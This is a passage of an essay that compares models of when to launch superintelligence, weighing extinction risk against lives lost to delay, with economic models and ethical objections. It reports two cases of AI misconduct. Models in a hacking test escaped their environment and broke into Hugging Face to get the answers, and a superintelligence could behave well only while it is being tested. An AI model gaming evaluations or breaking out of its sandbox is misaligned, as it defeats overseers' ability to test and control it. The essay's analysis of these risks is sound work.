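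The figures 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout his results because he assumes that progress slows down at each of these points, and it is often best to wait until the end of a productive stage and then launch. The recommended length of the pause therefore comes mostly from the assumed schedule, which is a judgement about research that nobody has done yet. There is a stronger case for the more general point that, if a month of work on the finished system improves safety more than a month of work beforehand, a pause of a given length does the most good once the system is finished.

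Bostrom also asks what would be best if people could shorten the first phase. In the same example, with a starting risk of 50%, it would be best to skip all five years, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. They would get superintelligence five years sooner, at a risk of about 26% instead of 20%. If the risk started at 80%, it would be better to use the whole five years and then pause for 2.2 more.

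He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for pausing at the end is stronger than the case for hurrying beforehand. In the model, the only downside of hurrying through the first phase is losing the safety research that would have been done in that time. But a rush could also make developers careless, or leave several of them so close together that none dares to pause. If hurrying raised the risk by more than a few percentage points, or made the pause at the end less likely, it could easily be worse than waiting.

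### If death rates change first

A treatment for ageing that arrived before superintelligence would remove most of the reason to hurry. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would involve now.

He also calculates what happens if death rates drop to 1 in 1,400 when superintelligence becomes available. If the system is ready today with a risk of 50%, and safety improves at 5% a year in the third stage of the pause, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 with a discount rate of 3%, and to about 15 with a rate of 1.5%. People would still launch eventually because he assumes that life afterwards would be twice as good. In the simple model, which has no discounting and no improvement in quality, they would have nothing to gain from a launch and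 would wait until the risk had disappeared.

One reader objected that Bostrom shows how much an ageing treatment developed without superintelligence would matter but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. The objection is fair, because a good chance of such a treatment would improve everyone's prospects during the wait and make the best launch date later. But no trial has yet shown that any drug slows human ageing, so relying on one would be risky.

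Bostrom accepted in the same discussion that better cryonics would be another reason to wait. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough to be revived, but hardly anyone uses them. If everyone who died before the launch were cryopreserved, and a successful superintelligence could revive half of them, we calculate that the best wait in the simple model would rise from 8.8 years to about 25.

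Death rates could also rise. Bostrom thinks a sudden change around the time of superintelligence is more likely to be an increase, because weaker AI could help people make biological weapons or set off a major war, while new medicines need years of trials. If the system were ready today and death rates doubled when it became available, the best pause would still be 1.3 years for a risk of 50%, but it would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6 for a risk of 80%.

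### Testing before launch

The models so far assume that everyone knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom also considers developers who don't know this. When the system is ready, they think the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average risk is 50%. They test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe, for example, has a 30% chance of failing its test.

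We calculate that the average risk is 40% at the first test. A pass lowers the developers' estimate to 24%, and a fail raises it to 64%. They then decide whether to launch or keep working until the next test. The best plan is now to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing, rather than set a date in advance.

In Bostrom's first example, where the system is ready today, the average wait with testing is 1.4 years if the true starting risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Compared with the best fixed launch date, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In his second example, where safety research stays productive for longer, testing instead shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Developers are still better off because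 they no longer hold back systems that are probably safe.

Testing raises the value of the outcome by at most 3.6% across Bostrom's eight examples, a small gain that he attributes partly to having assumed infrequent and insensitive tests. However, his model may overstate how reliably tests catch a dangerous system. It treats each result as independent evidence, so a dangerous system is very unlikely to pass many times in a row, but a superintelligence that recognised the tests and behaved well during them could pass every time. Bostrom also warns that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

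### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date for the population as a whole is not the best date for everyone in it. To see how much people's interests differ, we gave each age group its own death rate, again 1.5% a year at age 70 and doubling with every eight years of age. The risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. We counted every year of life equally and assumed that a successful launch restores everyone to youth.

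| Age now | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31 years | 10% |
| 50 | 19 years | 19% |
| 70 | 7 years | 34% |
| 90 | None | 50% |

Only about one in ten of today's 70-year-olds would live to see a launch on the best date for 30-year-olds. Launching on the best date for 70-year-olds would expose the young to more than three times the risk they would choose for themselves.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from it. He points out that the average person in a poor country has fewer years left than the average person in a rich country, even though poor countries have younger populations.

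It is less obvious whether old people count as badly off, because they have few years left but have already had many. Bostrom rejects the idea that past years should count against someone. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to the treatment just because he has lived for less time. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans, which are equal in this case.

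On that measure, the worst off in rich countries may be people now aged about 80, because younger people will probably benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people ever will. This again favours an earlier launch, although Bostrom isn't sure that it holds in poor countries, where many children die. On the full cup view, the best date would be much later, because the old have already had what matters and the young could lose it.

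All these comparisons measure how badly off people would be without superintelligence. If we instead measure how people's lives turn out, a child killed by a failed launch would be among the worst off, and giving priority to the worst off could favour waiting.

### Who decides to stop waiting

One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested that a society following this model could keep postponing the launch forever. If the best wait is three years today, people who repeat the calculation next year will have just as long to live, and will again decide to wait three years.

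In the simple model this doesn't happen, because the risk has fallen in the meantime. People who start at a 50% risk plan to launch when it reaches 32%. A year later, they will have the same target and be a year closer to it.

The worry is more serious when death rates depend on age. Bostrom notes that the people in charge might always come from a group that benefits from waiting. A 30-year-old is so unlikely to die this year that another year of safety research is nearly always worth it to her. She plans to launch when she is about 61. If another 30-year-old has replaced her by then, he will make the same calculation and wait. His successors will do the same until the risk is close to zero, by which time everyone who was 30 at the beginning may be dead.

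Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, because nobody can simply choose the launch date. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing and finds that position abhorrent.

Much of the paper's practical discussion covers how a pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it would help. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, or governments might exempt military projects, which could be more secretive and less careful. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, and people alive today would then never get the benefits.

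Bostrom thinks the likelihood of these problems depends on who pauses. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer than a company's pause, but would need an enforcement system that might outlive its purpose. He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to use its lead over competitors for extra safety work. That pause needs no new law and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, which might cover the 3.6 months in which he expects the fastest progress, but not the 1.3 years he recommends in many of his examples.

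## Economic models of growth, mortality and extinction risk

Bostrom measures the benefits of superintelligence mainly in years of life. Economists usually start by asking how much risk of extinction people should accept to become much richer. Their answer changes a great deal if AI also makes people live longer.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that society can run for as many years as it likes. Each year it runs, consumption grows by 10% and there is a 1% chance that everyone dies. Both the growth and the risk stop once society switches it off. Jones says he made up the 1% figure to show how the trade-off works.

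To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If *g* is the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk, running the AI for *T* years multiplies consumption by e^(*gT*) and leaves humanity with a survival probability of e^(−*δT*). A planner chooses *T* to maximise

e^(−*δT*) × *N* × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)) / *ρ*,

where *N* is the number of people, *c*₀ is consumption today, *u*(*c*) is the value of a year of life at consumption *c*, and *ρ* is the rate at which the planner discounts later years. *N* and *ρ* make no difference to the best choice, because they scale gains and losses equally. The planner should run the AI until

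*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is what a year of life is worth, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts this at about 6 for the average American today, based on $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

People will pay more for safety as they get richer, so the planner eventually stops. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written here as θ. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Jones finds:

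| θ | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never switches on the AI at any of these values of θ, because *g*/*δ* is then only 5 and a year of life is already worth more than that.

Jones points out that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption benefits them more. We calculate that if θ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption would want to run the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%, while someone with twice the average would not want to run it at all.

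The model exaggerates the case for AI by assuming that consumption doesn't grow without it. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, lets consumption grow by 2% a year when the AI is off. With θ just above 1, this change cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

### When AI also makes people live longer

Jones's second model offers a single choice between using AI permanently and never using it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100. If AI succeeds, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. The highest risk the planner should accept is

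*δ** = 1 − *U*₀/*U*(AI),

where *U*₀ is total welfare without AI and *U*(AI) is total welfare if AI succeeds. Jones's results are:

| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth adds little to well-being when θ is 2 or more, because well-being then has an upper limit. If θ is 2 and a year of life today has a value of 6, no amount of consumption can raise that value above 7, a gain of one sixth.

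Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Jones writes that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as existential risk, since both change how many years people live. He discounts the future at an effective 1% a year on top of the death rate, so a future in which 1% of people die each year is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 present years. With a death rate of 0.5%, it is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005) = 67. A planner who cared only about years of life would therefore accept an existential risk of up to 25% to halve the death rate.

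Jones doesn't model an end to ageing, but his formula can accommodate it. We calculated the highest acceptable risk for several kinds of success, with θ at 2:

| What AI success brings | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 10% growth, no change in death rates | 4.9% |
| Half the death rate, no extra growth | 26% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% |
| 10% growth and a life expectancy of 1,400 years | 50% |
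| 10% growth and no deaths at all | 53% |

Immortality adds so little to a life expectancy of 1,400 years because of the discount rate. At 1% a year, an endless life is worth only 100 present years. Without discounting, the highest acceptable risk for a life expectancy of 1,400 years would be about 93%. That is close to the 97% in Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching, and most of the difference arises because he assumes that people have 40 years left, not 100.

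Jones's planner counts people not yet born, whom a person-affecting view excludes, but these results don't depend on counting them. The birth rate enters his formula only by offsetting the discount rate, so a planner who ignored future people and discounted at 1% a year would accept the same risks.

Future people do matter when Jones lowers the effective discount rate to −0.45%, which means that births add to the value of the future faster than discounting reduces it. With infinite consumption and θ at 2, this change lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if death rates stay the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the change instead raises the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the population grows faster forever when births stay the same and fewer people die.

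That is a fragile reason for accepting a 91% risk. Jones also gives a simpler example in which the population doesn't keep growing. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, the population will eventually be twice as large. A utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for this.

This seems to conflict with *Astronomical Waste*, in which total utilitarians accept enormous delays to reduce existential risk slightly. The conflict disappears once waiting is possible, because a planner who could get the same longer lives later and at lower risk would wait.

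Jones's result also depends on extra years of life being worth as much as earlier ones. If their value diminishes with the curvature of 0.26 that Bostrom uses, the highest risk of death a person should accept to double her lifespan falls from 50% to 40%.

A more basic assumption is that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying in either case, but Jones notes that many people would find extinction worse. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason. Having children can partly make up for a person's own mortality if they care about those children, but extinction would kill the children too. Someone who accepts this should tolerate less extinction risk than Jones does for the same gain in lifespan.

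### Why another model accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious result. Their planner also chooses between AI and no AI, and a misaligned AI kills everyone immediately. An aligned AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but doesn't lengthen anyone's life. With θ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 0.28%. It rises to 45% with θ at 1 and falls to about 0.001% with θ at 2.

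These figures are much lower than Jones's partly because of risk aversion, but also because they imply a much higher value of life. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at a minimum level of consumption. We calculate that, for their results to hold, people today must consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so the minimum would be roughly a dollar a year by American standards. People today would already have more than 99% of the well-being that money could ever give them, and a year of life would be worth over 400 years of consumption. If a year of life is instead worth 6 years of consumption, as in Jones, and everything else stays the same, the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

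Longer lives would raise the acceptable extinction risk even without that change. If one percentage point of the 3% discount rate represents people's ordinary risk of dying, and AI would reduce this to 0.07% a year, the planner would accept an extinction risk of about 31%. Growiec and Prettner agree that lower mortality would favour the gamble, but the reduction they discuss is in other extinction risks, which they consider tiny compared with the risk from AI. A person's own chance of dying is much larger than those other risks.

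Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction at a later date. With θ at 1.5, the planner would accept this if extinction came at least 196 years after AI took over. With ordinary lifespans, nobody alive today would live to see it. If ageing ended and life expectancy rose to 1,400 years, about 87% of those who survived the takeover would still be alive when extinction came 196 years later.

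### What waiting changes

Neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner let the planner wait for safer AI. Binder's 2021 model does, but its only goal is that humanity survives and achieves its potential. Humanity faces a yearly hazard *h* of extinction from other causes, which an aligned superintelligence would end. If *A* is the probability that a launch would go well and *A*′ is how fast it is rising, the best time to launch is when

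*A*′/*A* = *h*.

Humanity should launch AI once the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to *h*, the yearly chance of extinction while waiting. If the risk of a failed launch falls at a constant proportional rate *r*, this happens when the risk reaches *h*/(*h* + *r*). With *h* at 0.1% a year and *r* at 10% a year, humanity should launch when the risk is about 1%.

If the hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, humanity is certain to die out unless it launches, so it should launch eventually, however dangerous the AI is. The rule can also lead to launching too soon. If safety research stalls for ten years before a breakthrough, waiting one more year may look pointless during the stall, even though waiting for the breakthrough would be better.

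The option to wait also makes a large difference to Jones's results. His planner would accept a 50% risk for a life expectancy of 1,400 years if the alternative were never to use AI. If the planner can instead wait while the risk falls by 5% a year, we calculate that it is best to wait until the risk is 13%, which takes about 26 years from a starting risk of 50%. This calculation uses the same death rate and discount rate but leaves out the gain in wealth.

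Houlden added a pause to the model in which society runs the AI for a limited time. He assumed 30% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, which a six-month pause would permanently reduce to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised the value of the future by 3.3% in the best case but lowered it in most others. It helped only if extra consumption kept most of its value and either the planner discounted the future little or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%.

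A pause is least useful to the planners who gain least from growth, because they would run the AI only briefly anyway. With θ at 2, Jones's rule has them stop after about five years, at a total risk of 5%, so a pause can remove little risk. Houlden also let the planner choose how long to pause, and found that the chosen pause could last years if safety improved quickly and the planner was patient. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had made him miss some cases in which a pause was worthwhile.

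His extended model doesn't let AI lengthen lives, so a pause delays wealth but doesn't deprive anyone of centuries of life. Adding life extension would increase what people lose by waiting, but also what they would lose in a failed launch.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) assumes that society will develop AI. US government agencies value preventing a death at around $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000 a year.

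How much of this to spend depends on how well the money works. In Jones's model, a one-off risk of extinction arrives after ten years. If each person spends *x*, the risk is

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀e^(−*αx*),

where *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share that spending could remove, and *α* is how effective the spending is. Jones sets *δ*₀ at 1% and *φ* at a half, and assumes that a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. He sets θ at 2 and discounts at 1% a year.

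The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

The result depends heavily on guesses about how effective safety work is, for which there is little evidence. Jones drew ten million random combinations of assumptions, with risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the combinations. In about two thirds it was at least 1% of GDP, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year (Stanford GSB, 2026). In his main case, spending nothing is best if safety work is a fifth as effective as he assumes, or if the initial risk is 0.1%.

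Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They see not having to rely on longtermism as an advantage, because longtermism would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today that democratic governments can't impose.

In his main case, Jones values a life at today's length. If everyone who survived could expect another 1,400 years, we calculate that the best level of spending on AI safety would rise from 15.8% of GDP to about 30%, almost the same result as including a future generation. The prospect of longer lives therefore raises both the risk worth accepting to get AI and the amount worth paying to make it safer.

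Life extension might also be expensive. Coey (2026) applies Robert Hall and Jones's earlier model of health spending to treatments that AI might make possible. People might spend a much larger share of their income on health if these treatments were feasible but costly, though not if they were cheap or if extra spending added few years of life. The models of AI risk treat longer life as a free result of success.

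### Where the models disagree

The table gives one main result from each model.

| Model | Whose welfare counts | What success brings | Does waiting improve safety? | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, limited use of AI | Everyone, with a constant population | 10% growth while AI runs | No | 33% if θ is 1, 4% if θ is 2 |
| Jones, permanent use of AI | Everyone, including future people at a discount | 10% growth and half the death rate | No | 29% if θ is 2 |
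| Growiec and Prettner | The average person at each time, including in future | 30% growth | No | 0.28% if θ is 1.5 |
| Houlden, without a pause | Everyone, with a constant population | 10% growth while AI runs | Not in this version | 14% if θ is just above 1 |
| Binder | Humanity as a whole | An end to other extinction risks | Yes | About 1% |
| Jones, spending on safety | People alive now | Not modelled | Only through spending | 0.67% left after spending |
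| Bostrom, simple timing model | People alive now | A life expectancy of 1,400 years | Yes | 32%, from a starting risk of 50% |

Binder and Bostrom differ mainly in their values. If we replace humanity's yearly risk of extinction in Binder's formula with Bostrom's 2.5% yearly risk of death for each person, the highest risk at which launching AI is worthwhile rises from about 1% to 20%. The rest of the difference comes from a factual assumption. Safety improves by 5% a year in Bostrom's example instead of 10%, which raises the figure to about 33%.

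Jones's results differ mostly because of a factual assumption about whether AI lowers mortality. With the same values, his planner accepts a 4.9% risk of extinction if AI does not lower mortality and a 29% risk if it does. Moral argument cannot settle which figure to use, because that depends on what AI can do for medicine.

Economists can try to measure the discount rate people apply to their own later years, but whether a government should give less weight to later generations is a moral question. Economists also estimate θ from people's choices about money, but using those estimates to decide how much extinction risk is acceptable is a moral choice.

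## Objections to trading extinction risk for longer lives

The timing models calculate which launch date for advanced AI would give people now alive the most years of life. Critics doubt that anyone has the right to risk everyone's survival on that basis. People who want faster AI reply that delay also causes deaths.

### Would people agree to the gamble?

Haggstrom thinks most people would refuse to accept a risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives. He writes that someone asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000 would think the question is mad, rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of the models could say that she misunderstands her own interests. Haggstrom regards that as a kind of paternalism, and he won't accept it when pursuing a longer life means a high chance that everyone dies.

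He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He doesn't ask for everyone's consent, because a single refusal would then prohibit superintelligence. His prediction about how people would answer is a guess, since the surveys of how long people want to live didn't cover extinction and the polls on the speed of AI didn't cover longer lives.

Bostrom replies that someone can work out how different launch dates would affect people without saying who should choose the date, just as a patient who decides whether to have an operation still wants to know the odds. He adds that the real decision will probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which way to nudge it. He treats the person-affecting view as one member of a "moral parliament", in which each moral view has some influence, rather than as the whole of ethics. He also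 says his paper prescribes no policy.

Haggstrom calls this a deniability clause. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing the case for existing people now and leaving future generations for a later paper that might come too late. This criticism has some force, because Bostrom states the paper's moral assumption near the beginning but concludes without qualification that surgery is the right comparison for superintelligence. He concedes that people may quote the paper without its caveats.

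A vote wouldn't necessarily rule out a risky launch. Suppose everyone voted for the date that gave them the longest life expectancy, with the risk starting at 50% and falling by 5% a year. If death rates depend on age, a 40-year-old, who is close to the median age of the world's adults, would choose to wait about 25 years and launch at a risk of 14%. Most younger people would wait longer, and most older people would wait less. A majority would refuse any such gamble only if they cared about something besides their own life expectancy.

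Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader argued that a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure hasn't harmed anyone. Another answered that a government that blocks AI research is more like a man who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. The first reader agreed that the gunman harms the patient, but denied that forcing a scientist to retire harms the people her discoveries would have helped. A ban also uses force, but launching advanced AI could endanger everyone, while the surgeon's operation endangers nobody besides the patient. That seems a good reason to demand more consent for a launch than for a delay, although the people who die waiting still lose just as much.

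### Killing some people or risking everyone

Bostrom says in a footnote that the catastrophe probability in his models can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills. A reader based an objection on this. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the simple model recommends launching when it reaches 32%. If only the expected number of life-years matters, a 32% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 32% of people chosen at random, about 2.6 billion. But hardly anyone would support killing 2.6 billion people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years.

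The reader adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the gamble worse than the killing, because survivors of the killing could still have children.

Bostrom replies that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equally good. He adds that egalitarians who care about how people's lives turn out would object to a lottery, because it gives everyone the same chance but leaves some people dead and others with centuries of life.

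The first reply works better for a government that fails to stop a launch than for the company that carries it out, because launching is also an act. A version of the case in which nobody sets out to kill also still seems horrible. In this version, a launch would certainly cure ageing but would kill a random third of humanity as an unavoidable side effect.

The second reply identifies a difference, but it is hard to believe the difference favours extinction. If the gamble fails, people end up equal only because those who would have survived the lottery die too, which benefits no one.

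Still, people accept policies that are sure to kill some people if everyone has an equal chance of benefiting. A vaccine that killed one person in a million would kill about 8,000 if everyone in the world took it, but many governments would approve it against a sufficiently dangerous disease. The objection is therefore strong against a 32% risk of extinction but much weaker against a very small one.

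### Who would get the longer lives

In the models, everyone who survives a successful launch gets the longer life. Another reader asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires did, in which case average life expectancy would rise by about four hours.

If one person in ten would get the treatment and nobody knew who, success would be worth an average of 176 years instead of 1,400, and the best wait before launch in the simple model would grow from 8.8 years to about 13. Someone who knew in advance that she would be left out would have no reason to accept the risk of a launch unless it improved her life in other ways. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country and participants in a successful launch might gain more than others, but his paper leaves such questions out.

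Some outcomes may also be worse than death. Several readers worried that a few people could gain total control over everyone else and treat them cruelly for a very long time. One reader replied that the powerful would have no economic reason to enslave anyone once machines did every job better. But many people in history have enjoyed domination for its own sake.

Adding fates worse than death to the simple model lowers the risk worth taking. If every failure were as bad as success is good, the highest risk at which people should launch would halve from 32% to 16%, and the best wait would rise to 22 years. If only one failure in ten were that bad, the limit would be 29% and the best wait would be two years longer than in the simple model. Fates worse than death greatly change the best launch date only if they make up a large share of failures.

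### How little future people have to count

The simple model gives no weight to people who don't exist yet. The table shows how the results change if they get a little weight. It assumes that a successful launch leads to the smallest future Greaves and MacAskill consider, or about 850,000 years of life for each person alive today. Until the launch, causes other than AI have a 7% chance of destroying humanity each century. The risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year.

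| Weight of a future person's year, compared with a year for someone alive now | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | 32% |
| One ten-thousandth | 10 years | 30% |
| One thousandth | 18 years | 20% |
| One hundredth | 53 years | 3% |
| Equal | 70 years | 1.4% |

Someone who gave a future person only a hundredth of the weight of a living one would launch at about a tenth of the risk that the simple model recommends. If humanity's future were larger, an even smaller weight would have the same effect.

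Even with a long wait, existing people could have long life expectancies. The reader who tested sacrificing a tenth of life expectancy for future generations also tested sacrificing half. This pushed every launch in Bostrom's table to at least 28 years away, but people could still expect more than 349 years of life if the starting risk was 50% or less.

Bostrom and his critics disagree about how much people care about the future. One critic pointed to rules that require nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. He is also confident that any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, though on Bostrom's assumptions it would be no loss. Bostrom answers that governments spend far more on comforts for today's citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, and leave large debts to later generations. Another reader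 mentioned falling birth rates.

These observations show that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but not that they care a thousand times less. The table suggests that the difference would have to be at least that large before concern for future people stopped affecting the date.

This is also a problem for people who accept person-affecting views. Many people now alive want their children to have children, or want humanity to continue. If what is good for a person includes getting what she wants, extinction would be worse for these people than their own deaths alone. Bostrom's models measure years of life and their quality, so they leave out this loss.

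One critic also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. They might have risked everything for faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Under Bostrom's models, that gamble wouldn't have been justified, because it had no real chance of success in 1900. But suppose the people of 1900 had accepted a one-in-three risk of extinction in exchange for a chance at longer lives, and humanity had died out. Nobody alive now would have been born, and on a view that counted only the people of 1900, that would not be a loss.

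### If AI replaced humanity

Some people who want faster AI think extinction caused by AI would not waste the future in the way *Astronomical Waste* describes. Unlike an asteroid, which might leave the planet without intelligent life, an AI that killed everyone would still exist and could build a civilisation and spread through the galaxy. If so, the main loss would be the deaths of eight billion people, which we would have to weigh against the deaths of those who would not live long enough if AI were delayed.

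They add that the dangers and benefits of advanced AI depend on the same ability. Most extinction scenarios assume an AI that can invent extraordinary technology, and such an AI could also cure ageing. They also distrust predictions about the distant future, because experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty years. They argue that nobody would start a war because of its expected benefits over the next billion years.

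One supporter of speed, for example, would accept a one-year delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay to reduce it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime.

That figure is too high. About 64 million people die each year, which makes 640 million in a decade, or perhaps 700 million as the population ages. Some of them would have died even with superintelligence. Both conclusions still hold after the correction. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would prevent 83 million expected deaths, far fewer than the 640 million during a decade's delay. Reducing it by ten points would prevent 830 million, far more than the 64 million during a one-year delay. But these examples settle little, because one reduces risk a hundred times as fast as the other. The break-even rate is about three-quarters of a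 percentage point a year, and the serious disagreements are about rates near that.

The argument about replacement is weaker. An AI civilisation might have no conscious beings in it, so nobody would enjoy the future it built. Supporters of speed reply that there is no good reason to think only biological brains can be conscious. That may be right, but a total utilitarian would need to be very confident about the value of what replaced us. In the example used for the table above, she would wait 56 years instead of 70 if an AI civilisation were half as valuable as a human one, and 25 years if it were 90% as valuable. She would launch at once only if it were at least 97% as valuable, since other disasters might then leave a worse future than a failed launch would.

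Killing and curing are also not perfectly symmetrical, because a treatment for ageing needs clinical trials, unlike a new disease. Extinction is an exception to the rule that long-term predictions are usually poor, because we can be sure that a country with no people left won't recover.

Supporters of speed argue more convincingly that technology becomes safe through use. People used aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics, saw what went wrong and fixed it. A long halt would interrupt that process, and weaker AI systems do provide such lessons. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test found a way out of their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to get the answers. Like an aeroplane crash, the break-in did limited damage, so OpenAI could learn from it, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI launch that killed everyone.

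### Safer ways to live longer

The case for speed weakens if people can live longer without superintelligence. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that curing most human disease would be possible in about five to ten years. If weaker AI systems could do this, death rates would fall before anyone had to decide whether to launch a superintelligence.

Even a modest chance that medicine will end ageing without superintelligence lengthens the best wait in the simple model, because people who lived to see that breakthrough could then wait until AI was safe. If the chance is 3% a year, or 26% over ten years, the best wait rises from 8.8 years to about 15, and the risk at launch falls from 32% to 23%. If the chance is 1% a year, the best wait is about 11 years.

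Nobody knows whether specialised medical AI would be enough. Progress in medicine depends on the rest of the economy. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which depended partly on an industry that could supply large amounts of liquid helium. On this view, the AI most useful to medicine is the general kind that can do almost any job, which is also the most dangerous kind. One reader of Bostrom's paper disagreed and thought AI could bring very ambitious benefits without being so general or independent. General AI might well discover more treatments, but testing would be slow whichever system designed them, which would reduce its advantage.

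Another possibility is to make people smarter before building superintelligence. Bostrom mentions that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to manage the transition. Children engineered today would need about twenty years to grow up, and about 1.3 billion people would die in that time.

Cryonics could serve as insurance for people who would otherwise die before life-extending treatments arrive. One reader noted that Bostrom's argument seems to favour it. A dying patient who has her brain preserved has little to lose, and if the method fails, nobody else dies. In surveys by researchers who favour brain preservation, neuroscientists gave a median chance of 40% that a well-preserved brain would keep its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25% chance that such a patient could ever be revived.

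If everyone who died before the launch had a 25% chance of revival after a successful one, the best wait in the simple model would be about 14 years instead of nine. If only one person in a hundred chose preservation, the best launch date would hardly change. Bostrom sees low uptake as the main difficulty. He calls the social obstacles formidable and points out that people may not want to wake up cut off from the life they knew. Some would also doubt that the person who woke up was the one who died.

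He also worries that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general collapse could ruin the lives of people waiting, even if humanity later recovered. But he accepts that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

### Putting it off again

A society that plans to launch in ten years may decide when the date comes to wait another ten. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. People often care much more about what happens now than about what happens slightly later, and all the danger of a launch is immediate.

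This kind of impatience would have to be extreme to delay a launch for long. Suppose the risk has fallen to 20%, well below the simple model's threshold for launching. A person would prefer to wait another year only if she valued each later year of her life at less than about 1.5% of the coming one.

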